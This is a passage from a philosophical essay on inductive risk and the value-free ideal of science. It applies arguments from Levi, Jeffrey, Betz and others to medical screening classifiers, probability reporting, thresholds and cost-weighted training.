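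### Accepting a claim without acting on it

Levi thought that Rudner's argument relied on the unstated premise that accepting a hypothesis is the same as choosing to act on it for some purpose. If that were true, the harm from acting mistakenly would have to affect how much evidence a scientist demands. But people accept many claims without any purpose in mind. An astronomer who accepts that a distant star has a planet has no plan that would fail if the planet didn't exist.

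Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, applied the distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic and still consistently refuse to support its general use until there have been more tests. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis usually also has a view about how good the evidence is, and may think it only just good enough for acceptance. "One may embrace before one is ready to trust," Audi writes. Audi grants that acceptance has some effect on what people do, since the same scientist would presumably take the drug if the only alternative were death.

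That concession leaves room for an argument that the philosopher James Leach made in 1968, which Franco revives in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*. Leach agreed that accepting a hypothesis is not the same as acting on it, but thought that accepting it disposes people to act on it when the occasion arises. If so, the harm from acting on a false hypothesis bears on whether it is reasonable to accept it. Leach's argument runs into difficulty because one hypothesis can lead to many actions. People might use the finding about the drug to save a dying patient, to sell the drug in every pharmacy or to plan another experiment on rats. A mistake would do a different amount of harm in each case, so no single level of evidence could suit them all.

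In 1977 J. C. Gaa put the objection in moral terms. Suppose a scientist has enough evidence about the chemistry of a lake for research purposes, but an official then needs the results to decide whether to treat an outbreak of algae. Mistakes could now do more harm. Gaa argued that if only scientific standards apply to science, the scientist has no reason to gather further evidence and so ought, as a scientist, to behave unethically. Audi replies that "the scientist as a scientist" is an abstraction. The actual person has moral duties like anyone else and should help the official if possible. But the official should hope that the figures come from a search for the truth and that the scientist has not adjusted them to suit a moral opinion.

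*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (Norton 2021) criticises Rudner for using "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist investigates nature and reports what the evidence supports. In the broad sense, a scientist is also a member of society who has to think about other people, for example when hiring staff or disposing of laboratory waste. Norton argues that ethical judgements about error belong to this broader role. They arise when a scientist recommends a way of preparing a drug in a published manual, or advises the military on whether a bomb test is safe. They are also fairly rare, because most hypotheses have no foreseeable effect on anyone. When Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, he could hardly have foreseen that physicists would one day build on it to make nuclear weapons, so he could not have demanded more evidence for that reason.

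Software can remove the gap between accepting a claim and acting on it. If a hospital's computer sends a recall letter to every woman whose mammogram the program flags, whoever sets the threshold decides who gets a letter, and nobody forms a belief about each woman before deciding what to do. By Norton's own account, setting that threshold belongs to the broader role, since it resembles recommending a procedure in a manual. Levi's distinction therefore protects a developer who reports how well the program did on past mammograms, but not the person who chooses the hospital's threshold.

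Some critics go further and deny that the distinction protects even the report. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, points out that scientific results circulate as public assertions, not private beliefs. Asserting something is an action, so ethical reasons can bear on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, answer that people have different duties when they speak and when they carry out a policy. A researcher who publishes a finding has to be honest about the methods and the remaining doubt, while a policymaker has to weigh what the policy would do to people. This seems right for a paper that describes a classifier's errors, but it is less convincing for the classifier's labels. If a hospital has arranged for nobody to look at a mammogram again after the classifier labels it "no sign of cancer", the label is a statement that also ends the woman's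 examination.

### How cautious to be

Even someone who only wants to know the truth has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. The psychologist and philosopher William James described this problem in his 1896 essay *The Will to Believe*. He wrote that people who seek knowledge follow two commands, to believe truth and to shun error, and that these can conflict. A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, but would have to believe everything to be sure of believing every truth.

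Henschen explains that Levi, writing in 1962, described an inquirer who seeks only the truth, has no preference among the hypotheses, and regards no error as worse than any other. That last condition seems impossible to meet in a statistical test, because choosing a significance level means accepting a higher risk of one kind of error to lower the risk of the other. Levi proposed that scientists suspend judgement when a result is not significant, so that if they miss a real effect, they have left a question open but have not made a mistake. The significance level then shows roughly how cautious the inquirer is.

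In his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*, Levi turned this idea into a formula. An answer is worth more if it is likely to be true and if it rules out more possibilities. He scored an answer as

**probability that the answer is true − q × share of the possibilities it leaves open**

where q is a number between 0 and 1. A low q means that the inquirer is cautious and cares little about getting an informative answer. The inquirer accepts whichever answer has the highest score.

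Suppose a patient is either ill or healthy, and p is the probability of illness. The answer "ill" leaves one of the two possibilities open, so it scores p − q/2. The answer "healthy" scores (1 − p) − q/2. Suspending judgement amounts to answering "either ill or healthy", which is certainly true but leaves both possibilities open, so it scores 1 − q. "Ill" scores higher than suspending judgement when p − q/2 > 1 − q, that is, when p > 1 − q/2. Likewise, the inquirer accepts "healthy" only when the probability of being healthy exceeds 1 − q/2.

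The table applies this to the 10,000 people in the screening example. The three thresholds divide them into four groups, in which 50.5%, 13.3%, 2% and about 0.1% have the condition. For simplicity, each person gets their group's average probability.

| q | Probability needed for a label | Labelled ill | Undecided | Labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 198 (98 of them healthy) | 0 | 9,802 (100 of them ill) |
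| 0.2 | 90% | 0 | 650 | 9,350 (40 of them ill) |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0 | 2,150 | 7,850 (10 of them ill) |

When q is 1, the inquirer labels everyone and chooses the clinic's strict rule, which was the most accurate. So accuracy has a good claim to be a canon of inference. An inquirer who wants correct labels, has to label every case and has no preference between the two kinds of error will choose the most accurate rule without considering what happens to anyone.

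Levi's formula also avoids a problem that Audi raises for simpler canons. Suppose the rule is to accept anything with a probability of at least 99.9%. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so people following the rule would accept that each ticket will lose, although they know that one will win. Under Levi's formula, an inquirer who wants to know which ticket will win rules out a ticket only if its chance of winning is below q/1,000. Every ticket's chance is exactly 1/1,000, so the inquirer rules out none.

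But the formula does not supply q. The clinic's data are the same in every row of the table, and q alone determines whether 0, 650 or 2,150 people remain undecided. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can fix the balance between saying true things and avoiding error. The first aim pushes an analyst to say more and the second to say less, and any method for combining them already assumes how important each is. James thought that people settle the matter by temperament, which Levi wanted the canons to exclude. In 1960 Levi left open whether the canons would lead every investigator to the same minimum probability.

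Audi thinks the neutral view can survive even if there is no single correct minimum standard for accepting a hypothesis. Some people are stricter than others about which shades they call blue, and nobody takes this for a moral disagreement. Scientists can likewise differ in how strict they are about calling a hypothesis acceptable. Audi agrees with Rudner that adopting a standard of acceptance is an evaluation, but says Rudner did nothing to show that it has to be a moral one. An agent whose only aims were to believe truths and avoid errors would also need a standard. It could adopt one in advance and apply it to every hypothesis without asking each time what harm a mistake would do.

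This is a good reply to the claim that every standard of evidence requires ethics, but a weaker defence of any particular standard. Two researchers may choose different values of q simply because one wants an answer more than the other, and neither needs a moral reason for the choice. But neither can show that the other is wrong, and Audi lists as an unsolved problem how anyone could objectively determine when there is enough evidence to accept a hypothesis.

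Norton thinks accuracy is neutral for a different reason, that it isn't a value at all. People choose their values freely and care about them for their own sake. Accuracy, by which Norton means agreement with what people observe, is a means of getting closer to the truth, and the world determines whether it works. The stars don't predict anything just because astrologers value them. Norton therefore prefers to call accuracy a criterion. The point also applies to labels, since the strict rule is right about 98.02% of the people in the example whatever anyone thinks of it. But the world doesn't determine whether 98.02% is enough, or whether finding 60 more ill people would justify a lower figure.

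### Reasons that come from research

Henschen argues that scientists can choose a level of caution for reasons that have nothing to do with who benefits. His main case is the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery physicists announced in 2012. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal less than once in three million tries. They have technical reasons for being so strict. They search for the particle at many possible masses, which makes a chance signal at one of them more likely. Their statistical models may also be slightly wrong. And other physicists would build on the discovery, so a false one would misdirect years of research.

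This last reason also explains why a scientist who cares only about knowledge might treat one error as worse than the other. Henschen applies it to Douglas's dioxin case. A truth-seeking researcher would start from the hypothesis that dioxins do not cause cancer, because rejecting it would be a discovery and others would then study the mechanism. The researcher would demand strong evidence, count the doubtful slides as healthy, and suspend judgement if the evidence fell short. Regulators could still restrict dioxins on suspicion alone.

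One objection is that such a researcher would unintentionally serve the chemical industry. Henschen answers that the same policy can also work against an industry. When a company wants to show that the benefits of an antidepressant outweigh its risks, that claim counts as the discovery, so the strict standard makes it harder to establish. Henschen adds that a researcher who suspends judgement has not declared dioxins safe.

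Part of this defence is unconvincing. Counting a doubtful slide as healthy is different from suspending judgement about it, and a regulator who sees only the final count can't tell how many slides were doubtful. The defence is also hard to apply to software that has to answer yes or no. If a screening program has no "undecided" option, people with doubtful results either get a follow-up appointment or go home. Someone sent home with an undetected tumour faces the same harm whether the program's designer meant to judge them healthy or only to suspend judgement.

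Brown rejects the idea that technical reasons are free of values. Henschen reserves the term "value judgement" for judgements about how well particular people or groups would do, and calls the physicists' reasons pragmatic. Brown considers pragmatic considerations one kind of value judgement, no less problematic than the rest. The philosopher Kent Staley, from whom Henschen borrows some of his material on the Higgs case, suggested that physicists may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment and protect their funding. Henschen dismisses this as speculation, and doubts that the wider community of physicists would accept a standard that served only to benefit particular people.

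The disagreement is partly about words. Brown is right that a standard based on saving other researchers from wasted work is not value-free in the strictest sense, because saving them that work is a practical good. But using such a standard doesn't require deciding whose health or money matters more. The Higgs case suggests that the needs of later research can sometimes justify a standard of evidence without a further ethical reason.

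### Whether ethical values would weaken the conclusions

Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that the possibility of error does not by itself make scientists' thresholds arbitrary. There may be no good reason to put a threshold at exactly one point, but the line between short and tall people is just as fuzzy, and both words are still useful. Ethical values wouldn't make a scientific threshold sharper. If feminist researchers relaxed the significance level in a study of whether a drug causes breast cancer, to avoid overlooking a danger to women, results just above and just below the new level would still be almost identical.

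Critics can reply that they object to the general level, not the exact point. Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer that researchers want as many true discoveries and as few false ones as possible, and that the best balance depends on facts about a field, such as the usual size of its studies and the share of its hypotheses that are true. Conventional thresholds, such as the 5% level, will therefore differ between fields that differ in these respects, even if the fields work them out in the same way. Shared standards also let researchers combine results. If one team accepts findings at a strict level and another at a loose one, anyone who treats both sets of findings as equally well established will be misled.

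These are good reasons for having a common standard and for not changing it from one hypothesis to the next, but they don't fully determine what the standard should be. The clinic in the screening example knows how many people are ill and how each rule performs, but it still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional case it detects. A research field also has to decide how many false discoveries to accept for each additional true one, though it may be able to decide this by considering what would help later research.

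Uygun Tunç and Tunç also think that ethical values would do damage. Douglas lets these values affect how much evidence scientists require, but doesn't count them as evidence. Uygun Tunç and Tunç ask what limits this influence. A researcher can find support for almost anything if the standard of evidence is loose enough, and a company can dismiss any evidence that its product is harmful if the standard is strict enough. They argue that an epistemic limit would bring back the value-free ideal, and that having no limit would lead to wishful thinking. But an epistemic rule could exclude absurd standards of evidence and still let scientists choose among several reasonable ones on ethical grounds.

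They are more persuasive when they point out a circularity. Policymakers use estimates of error to decide which risks to take, and they can't weigh those risks properly if researchers have already adjusted the estimates out of worry about the same risks. Suppose a developer worried about missed cases exaggerates how many the clinic's middle rule would miss. The clinic, which has its own view of how bad a missed case is, would then allow for the same worry a second time and might choose a looser rule than it would have wanted. This is a strong reason to keep ethics out of the *measurement* of errors, and most critics of the value-free ideal could accept it.

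Henschen adds that people need the ideal to object to biased research. He cites a comparison in which 5% of published reports on new drugs were unfavourable when the manufacturer had paid for the research, and 38% when an independent source had. Henschen thinks critics can call the manufacturers' studies biased only if researchers can decide what to believe without regard to anyone's interests. That goes too far, since a critic could also object that the companies had put profit above patients. But the objection is simpler and has wider appeal when everyone accepts a standard that doesn't depend on who is paying. The same is true when a software company reports the accuracy of its own product.

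Another argument of Uygun Tunç and Tunç rests on a more controversial assumption, that social values are subjective. On their view, people who disagree about social values can't expect to reach agreement by reasoning, whereas evidence should eventually settle disputes about epistemic values. Franco shows that earlier defences of neutral science often relied on a similar idea. In the mid-twentieth century, Herbert Feigl, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel separated science from ethics in ways that resembled the philosopher Charles Stevenson's theory that moral judgements express attitudes and are used to influence people. On that theory, evidence could not support "killing is wrong", because it is not a statement of fact.

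The argument from subjectivity depends on this theory of ethics, which many philosophers reject. Franco gives the example of Philippa Foot, who argued in 1958 that some value judgements follow from facts. Calling an act rude expresses disapproval, but the word applies only if the act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, which is a matter of fact. Brown also objects to the assumption that values are merely private preferences, because people can have better or worse reasons for them.

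The neutral view does not depend on that argument. In 1974 Robert Alexander argued that even if moral judgements follow from facts, scientists have finished their job once they have stated the facts. Franco objects that this assumes a clean separation between believing and acting, which Leach had denied. Whatever the outcome of that dispute, Levi and Audi can accept that there are objective moral truths and still defend neutrality, by holding that such truths are not evidence about whether a patient has cancer.

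### A research benchmark and a screening tool

The neutral view works well for a research benchmark, a public set of test cases that researchers use to compare models. Suppose two models label the same 10,000 images. Model A is right and model B wrong on 140 of them, B is right and A wrong on 100, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. A's accuracy is therefore 0.4 percentage points higher. If the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A researcher who uses the 5% significance level will accept that A is more accurate on images of this kind, while one who insists on 0.1% will suspend judgement. They can argue about how cautious to be in the way Henschen describes, by asking how much other researchers would lose by building on a false result. Neither has to consider the people who might be affected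 by the model's use, such as patients, even if the images are mammograms.

The benchmark also has rules that closely resemble Levi's canons. Researchers shouldn't train a model on the test cases, or run many versions and report only the luckiest. A researcher who follows these rules and reports the result has made no ethical judgement about the errors. Someone else may later read the result and put model A into a hospital. If the researcher could foresee this, then by Audi's account they ought to mention the benchmark's limits, though as a person and not as "the scientist as a scientist".

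However, the benchmark supports only the conclusion that A is more accurate than B, and it would support this equally well if both models were far too poor to use. The clinic has to decide whether a model is good enough and where to put the threshold, and the canons aren't enough to settle either question. With q at 0.2, Levi's formula left 650 people's cases undecided. The clinic can offer them all a follow-up appointment, which is the middle rule, or send them all home, in which case it finds nobody who is ill. Its choice affects the 160 ill people and 490 healthy people in this group.

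The clinic could avoid the undecided group by setting q to 1 and using the most accurate rule. It would then be relying on a standard that suits an inquirer who regards all errors as equally bad. That attitude is reasonable for a researcher who is comparing models and has no stake in the answer, but a clinic that adopts it treats a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. The clinic could not justify this to a patient whose illness it missed by saying that accuracy is a canon of inference, because Levi's own defence of the canons depends on separating what to believe from what to do.

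An engineer who builds the tool may still be able to leave that question to someone else. If the clinic orders a program that finds at least 80% of cases and falsely flags at most 5% of healthy people, the engineer can test whether a model meets that specification without judging whether it is the right one. The middle rule meets it. Levi's phrase about making no further value judgements fits the engineer's work at this stage, but only because the clinic has already decided which errors to tolerate.

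## The view that algorithms should report probabilities and leave decisions to others

A clinic that gives its engineer a specification must choose an error tolerance before the engineer can test anything. It could instead order a program that has no threshold and only reports each person's probability of being ill, leaving the clinic to decide whom to flag. The engineer would then have no tolerance to justify, as long as the probabilities depend only on the evidence. Philosophers have debated this division of labour since the 1950s, and researchers have recently tested part of it on real classifiers.

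### Jeffrey's proposal

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that anyone whose job is to accept or reject hypotheses has to make value judgements. Rudner concluded from this that scientists make value judgements, but Jeffrey concluded that accepting and rejecting hypotheses isn't their job. He suggested that scientists should work out how probable each hypothesis is on the current evidence, and that the people who have to act should combine this probability with what they stand to gain or lose.

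Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it fairly probable that the whole batch is free of live virus. Whether it is probable enough to use the batch depends on who will receive the vaccine, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. It could be children or pet monkeys. Suppose the probability is 99%. A doctor who thinks that injecting children with live virus is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away a good batch needs to be about 99.9% sure, and so rejects the batch. A vet who thinks that injecting monkeys with live virus is only 20 times as bad needs to be about 95% sure, and so uses it.

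A scientist who accepted that the batch was safe would mislead the doctor, while one who rejected that claim would deprive the vet of a usable batch. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for less dangerous uses. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give the doctor and the vet the same probability or make a separate decision for each. Separate decisions are hardly practical for a law of nature, because people rely on it for so many purposes. Jeffrey did away with acceptance, whereas Levi kept it but separated it from action.

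Jeffrey listed some "great difficulties" with his proposal. It needs a theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, but philosophers didn't agree on one, and scientists would find such a theory hard to apply. The proposal also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. Jeffrey conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but denied that they could rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

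Some of this does not apply to software. Most classifiers already compute a score before they issue a label, so reporting a number fits normal practice. Developers can also test whether the numbers are calibrated without settling what probability is.

### One score for several users

Suppose a program gives three clinics the probabilities from the screening example, which are 50.5%, 13.3%, 2% or about 0.1%, depending on a person's group. Clinics with cost ratios of 1, 10 and 100 can use these to derive the strict, middle and loose rules, respectively. Each clinic gets the rule that suits its ratio, and the developer doesn't need to know any of the ratios.

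If the program reported only the middle rule's labels, two of the clinics would be worse off. Among the 650 flagged people, they couldn't tell the 198 most likely cases from the other 452, and they couldn't tell the 1,500 people with a 2% chance from everyone else labelled healthy. By the earlier cost table, the total cost would rise from 2,960 to 4,490 for the clinic with a ratio of 100, and from 198 to 530 for the one with a ratio of 1. Probabilities also help when patients at the same clinic disagree. Given the same 5% chance of disease, someone who dreads a biopsy and someone whose sister died of the disease can reasonably choose differently.

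Jeffrey's proposal works only where somebody is available to make the decision. Johnson allows that the value-free ideal might survive if it covers only updating probabilities on a fixed set of evidence, but argues that machine learning confined to that role would be of very limited use. Many organisations install a program so that it will block a payment or apply the brakes without asking anyone. A carmaker can't ask the driver to weigh needless braking against a collision whenever a shadow crosses the road. It has to choose a threshold in advance, and that choice needs the same justification as any other threshold. For such a product, the proposal at most moves the judgement about errors from the people who estimate the probabilities to the people who set the threshold, who may work for the same company.

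### Whether reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis

Rudner had already replied in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that reporting a probability p means accepting a second hypothesis, that the probability is p. The evidence for this hypothesis is never complete either, so the scientist must again decide whether it is strong enough. Assigning a probability to this hypothesis raises the same problem.

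Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, though he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Another of his examples helps explain the reply. Someone who offers odds of 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold is 80% confident that it will. The person can express this confidence by betting, without first considering the claim "my confidence should be 80%" and deciding that there is enough evidence for it.

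Philosophers still disagree about whether a degree of confidence is a thought about probability. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz defends the view that it is and responds to an opposing argument based on cases where people can't tell which way their evidence points. Someone may know that the evidence either strongly supports a claim or strongly undermines it, without knowing which. That person can be about 50% confident in the claim without thinking that the evidence makes it about 50% probable. If Lennertz's defence succeeds, Rudner was right that a confident person has a view about a probability. But Rudner's argument also requires the person to decide that the evidence for this view is strong enough given the harm a mistake could do, and that doesn't follow.

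Parker and Winsberg (2017, *Values and evidence*) note that the regress assumes people can be uncertain what the probability is. An ideal reasoner never would be, but they find the assumption plausible for real people, and it is certainly plausible for developers. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 people to whom it gives a 10% chance of illness, and 85 of them turn out to be ill. If the model were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in eight. The developer has to decide whether the model is calibrated well enough to release. The difference between 8.5% and 10% doesn't matter to a clinic that flags people at a 50% chance of illness. But a clinic that considers a missed illness 10 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of about 9.1%, so it should flag these people if their true chance is 10% and not if it is 8.5%.

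Rudner's objection applies to the decision to release a model, but the developer can make that decision less important by publishing the test result, 85 out of 1,000, along with the model. There is very little doubt about how many people in the test were ill, so the developer risks much less by reporting the count than by vouching for the model. The regress has no logical end, but each step can involve less risk than the one before.

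### Hedged claims

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, generalised this strategy. He started from a political reason for keeping values out of scientific advice. He held that in a democracy, elected institutions should choose the public's goals, and a handful of experts shouldn't settle them by building their own values into the findings. He thought Rudner and Douglas had made a good argument on one questionable assumption, that advisers must deliver plain statements such as "dioxins cause cancer", when they can hedge instead. In Douglas's dioxin case, advisers could report a range of tumour counts to cover the doubtful slides, calculate the danger under both competing dose models, and show how the conclusion changes with the significance level.

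Betz departs from Jeffrey in arguing that advisers can hedge without giving probabilities. Advisers who know too little to give a probability can say that an outcome is possible, or that they have been unable to rule it out. They can also say what follows if certain error rates are accepted. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, ranging from barely understanding a process, which scientists should acknowledge, to knowing enough to give a full probability distribution.

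Douglas anticipated this reply. She argued that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that treating the remaining doubt as unimportant is always a moral judgement. Betz answered that this is true of some hedged statements, but the objection requires it to be true of all. Advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. Such claims could in theory be false, but policymakers rely on them every day without weighing the consequences of error.

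A reported probability range may be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a program reports only that a patient's chance of illness is between 5% and 15%. The clinics with ratios of 1 and 100 can still decide, because the whole range lies below the first clinic's threshold of 50% and above the second's of 1%. The clinic with a ratio of 10 can't, because its threshold of 9.1% falls inside the range. A narrower range would help this clinic but would be wrong more often, so choosing the width means choosing how often the program may be wrong. The program could report several ranges and let the clinic choose among them, but a busy nurse would find this harder to use than a statistician would.

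Advisers also have to fit what they believe into a form that their audience has chosen. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that advisers make value judgements, at least implicitly, when their beliefs don't match any of the available options. IPCC authors, for example, often use a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" means one above 90%. An author whose estimate wavers between 60% and 75% has to decide whether "likely" would be an exaggeration. Stephen John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, likewise argues against Betz that the IPCC still has to translate its claims.

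Betz has a partial answer, because the IPCC's categories overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so an unsure author can always choose the weaker term and still say something true. But the weaker term gives readers less information. Parker and Winsberg describe an IPCC assessment of one scenario for greenhouse gas emissions in which every model projection showed more than 2°C of warming by 2100. The IPCC authors called such warming "likely". A reader who saw only this word couldn't tell whether they put the probability at 70% or 98%.

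Software developers face Steele's problem whenever they simplify a score for display. A program that rounds to the nearest 5% will show an 8% risk as 10%, which puts it above the 9.1% threshold. Nobody has to make an ethical judgement each time the program rounds a score, but the developer's choice of rounding rule still changes what happens to these patients.

### Modelling choices behind a probability

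Daniel Steel (2015), in *Acceptance, values, and probability*, argues that values can affect a probability itself as well as how people report it. People seldom have the exact degrees of belief that a probability calculation needs as inputs, so they choose convenient ones. Steel treats these inputs as something scientists accept or reject, so the argument from inductive risk applies to them.

Suppose a clinic has records of 50 past patients who closely resemble a new one, and 4 of them, or 8%, were ill. With so few records, a statistician might combine this frequency with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the records about how common the illness is likely to be. One standard prior treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one ill and one healthy patient, so the estimate becomes 5/52, or 9.6%. Another prior starts from the 2% illness rate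 among all screened people and gives it the weight of 50 extra patients, one of them ill. The estimate then becomes 5/100, or 5%.

If a false negative counts as ten units and a false positive as one (a cost ratio of 10), the clinic should flag a patient whose chance is 9.6%, but not one whose chance is 8% or 5%. The table shows that a small change in the reported probability can reverse the decision.

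| Reported probability | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of not flagging | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.80 | Don't flag |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Flag |

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of being ill, but the program reports 8% for all of them. The clinic flags nobody and misses 100 ill people, a loss of 1,000 units. With the right figure, it would have flagged everyone and caused 900 false alarms, a loss of 900 units. By the clinic's own weighting, mistakes near the threshold do fairly little harm, because flagging and not flagging lead to almost the same loss there. But this mistake harms only the 100 ill people and spares the 900 healthy people a false alarm.

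More data would reduce the problem. If the clinic had records of 5,000 similar patients, 400 of whom had been ill, all three methods would give about 8% and none would lead the clinic to flag the patient. The statistician can also defend a prior on purely epistemic grounds, for example by showing that the patient resembles the general screening population. Steel's argument is strongest when there are few records and the evidence doesn't favour any of the priors.

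Dressel considers ties of this sort in *Inductive risk* by imagining a perfect scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. This scientist must make a choice about method, such as whether to use a certain model, and gives the scientific benefits a weight of T and all other benefits a weight of 1 − T. The scientist could set T to 1 and still reach a decision, so Dressel concludes that Rudner was wrong to think that even a perfect scientist *has* to make ethical judgements, at least in a sense that threatens the value-free ideal.

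However, Dressel thinks the perfect scientist sometimes *ought* to make them. When two options are equally good for science but one would do more good outside it, rolling a die to choose between them would be irrational and even blameworthy, since choosing the more beneficial option would be no worse for science. If one option is clearly better for science, the perfect scientist chooses it whatever its effects outside science. Dressel expects near-ties to be fairly common, especially in young fields and where the evidence supports only a range of probabilities.

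Dressel's rule is awkward to apply to the clinic's statistician. If nothing in the evidence favours either prior, the statistician should apparently use the one that would do patients more good, perhaps the one that gives 9.6%. But this would be the double counting Uygun Tunç and Tunç object to, since the clinic's cost ratio already allows for the harm of a missed illness. A statistician who serves several clinics may also not know which estimate would help. It would be better to report both estimates with the assumption behind each, as Betz recommends. Dressel's rule suits decisions where only one option can be chosen, such as which data to collect next.

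Parker and Winsberg describe how forecasters' priorities can influence the probabilities they report, even when they don't prefer one kind of error to another. Forecasters often can't calculate a probability from everything they know, so they use a simplified computer model in place of some of that knowledge. The model's builders have to decide which quantities it should get right. A national weather service, for example, may care most about rainfall and surface temperature in its own country and tolerate simplifications that make its forecasts worse elsewhere. With different priorities, it would have built a somewhat different model and would report somewhat different probabilities.

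Forecasters can't easily correct for this. Teams add to large models over many years, and a later team may represent one process in a way that happens to cancel an older error in another. Fixing that error can then make the forecasts worse. Agreement between models doesn't prove much either, since their builders may have had the same priorities and made the same simplifications.

In Ward's classification of claims about values, this influence is causal. The weather service's priorities helped produce the figure of 30% for rain tomorrow, but a forecaster doesn't need an ethical reason to report it. Parker and Winsberg themselves say that the influence isn't especially likely to lead to wishful thinking. Caring about German rainfall doesn't make a German weather service tend to predict more or less rain in Hamburg.

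Developers' priorities can still put some people at a disadvantage. Parker and Winsberg give the example of African countries that depend on global forecasts from Europe and North America. If the builders of those models treated African rainfall as a low priority, people there may get worse warnings of floods and droughts. Similarly, a medical model whose developers worked hardest on the patients of one large hospital could be less accurate for patients elsewhere. A clinic with different patients may be unable to tell that a reported risk of 8% is less reliable for them.

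### Training without the cost ratio

If users are to supply their own cost ratios, the developer has to train the model without one. A developer who knows that missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm could instead write this into the loss function, which might produce a model that is better at finding pneumonia. Elkan doubted in 2001 that this would make much difference.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model with a weighted loss function can make it worse. They used two standard tasks, detecting diseases in chest X-rays and sorting small photographs by subject, with a different type of neural network for each. In each experiment they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained some models with these weights in the loss function. They trained others with the ordinary loss function and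 applied the weights to the finished model's probabilities afterwards. They repeated each training procedure five times and scored both sets of models on new images by the weighted loss, which only the first set had been trained to reduce.

| Class with extra weight | Average loss, weights in training | Average loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
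| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (cloudy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

For pneumonia, ordinary training followed by adjustment did better than training with weights in every run and at every stage of training. Its worst score was 0.755, while the best score with weights in training was 0.796 (lower is better). The advantage was smaller and less consistent when Autor and colleagues scored the final labels instead of the probabilities. It was 5.8% for pneumonia, and on average there was no advantage for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

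Their explanation is that a loss function does two jobs. It determines which answer is best given what the model has learned so far, and it determines how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell more cases apart. Heavy weights do the first job correctly but can spoil the second. With only two classes and weights of 99 to 1, the answer that minimises the loss for a patient with true probability q is

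**99q / (99q + 1 − q)**

This gives 50% for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is 1%, about 92% for one whose chance is 10%, and 99% for one whose chance is 50%. Learning to distinguish the 10% patients from the 50% patients would barely change the model's answers or reduce its loss, so training does little to teach the distinction. Ordinary training keeps the answers at 10% and 50%, so learning the distinction reduces the loss considerably.

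The result may not hold everywhere, because Autor and colleagues tested two tasks and didn't examine what happens when the patients change after training. Their theory implies that heavy weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might do better on problems where early learning is very easy. They also report each run at its best point on the test images, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would in use.

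This supports Jeffrey's proposal, because it suggests that a developer can leave the cost ratio to the users without making the model worse for them. It also weakens Karaca's case that the costs belong inside the training. But the costs are still needed. When Autor and colleagues left the weights out altogether, the models did much worse on the weighted measures than those trained with weights. Somebody still has to set the cost ratio, and nothing in the X-rays shows that it should be 99 instead of 20. The ordinary loss function is also a choice, and may involve its own assumptions about costs.

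Computer scientists have also asked whether one model can provably serve every user. Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Omnipredictors* (2022), gave the name omnipredictor to a model with the following guarantee. Take any loss function from a broad family and any comparison set of models. A user who adjusts the omnipredictor's output to that loss function will do almost as well as with the best model in the comparison set, even if the user picks that model with the loss function in mind:

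**user's expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss in the comparison set + a small margin**

Ordinary calibration isn't enough for this. The calibrated model that gave 100 people a 10% risk couldn't help a clinic flag only the half whose risk was really 18%. Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration is enough. This stricter condition requires the probabilities to match the frequencies within many overlapping groups as well as overall. If a rule in the comparison set can separate the two halves, a multicalibrated model must separate them too. In 2025 Princewill Okoroafor, Robert Kleinberg and Michael Kim found a method for cases that arrive one at a time. Its total excess loss grows at almost the same rate as that of the best method for a single known loss function. In theory, then, leaving the loss function open adds very little loss.

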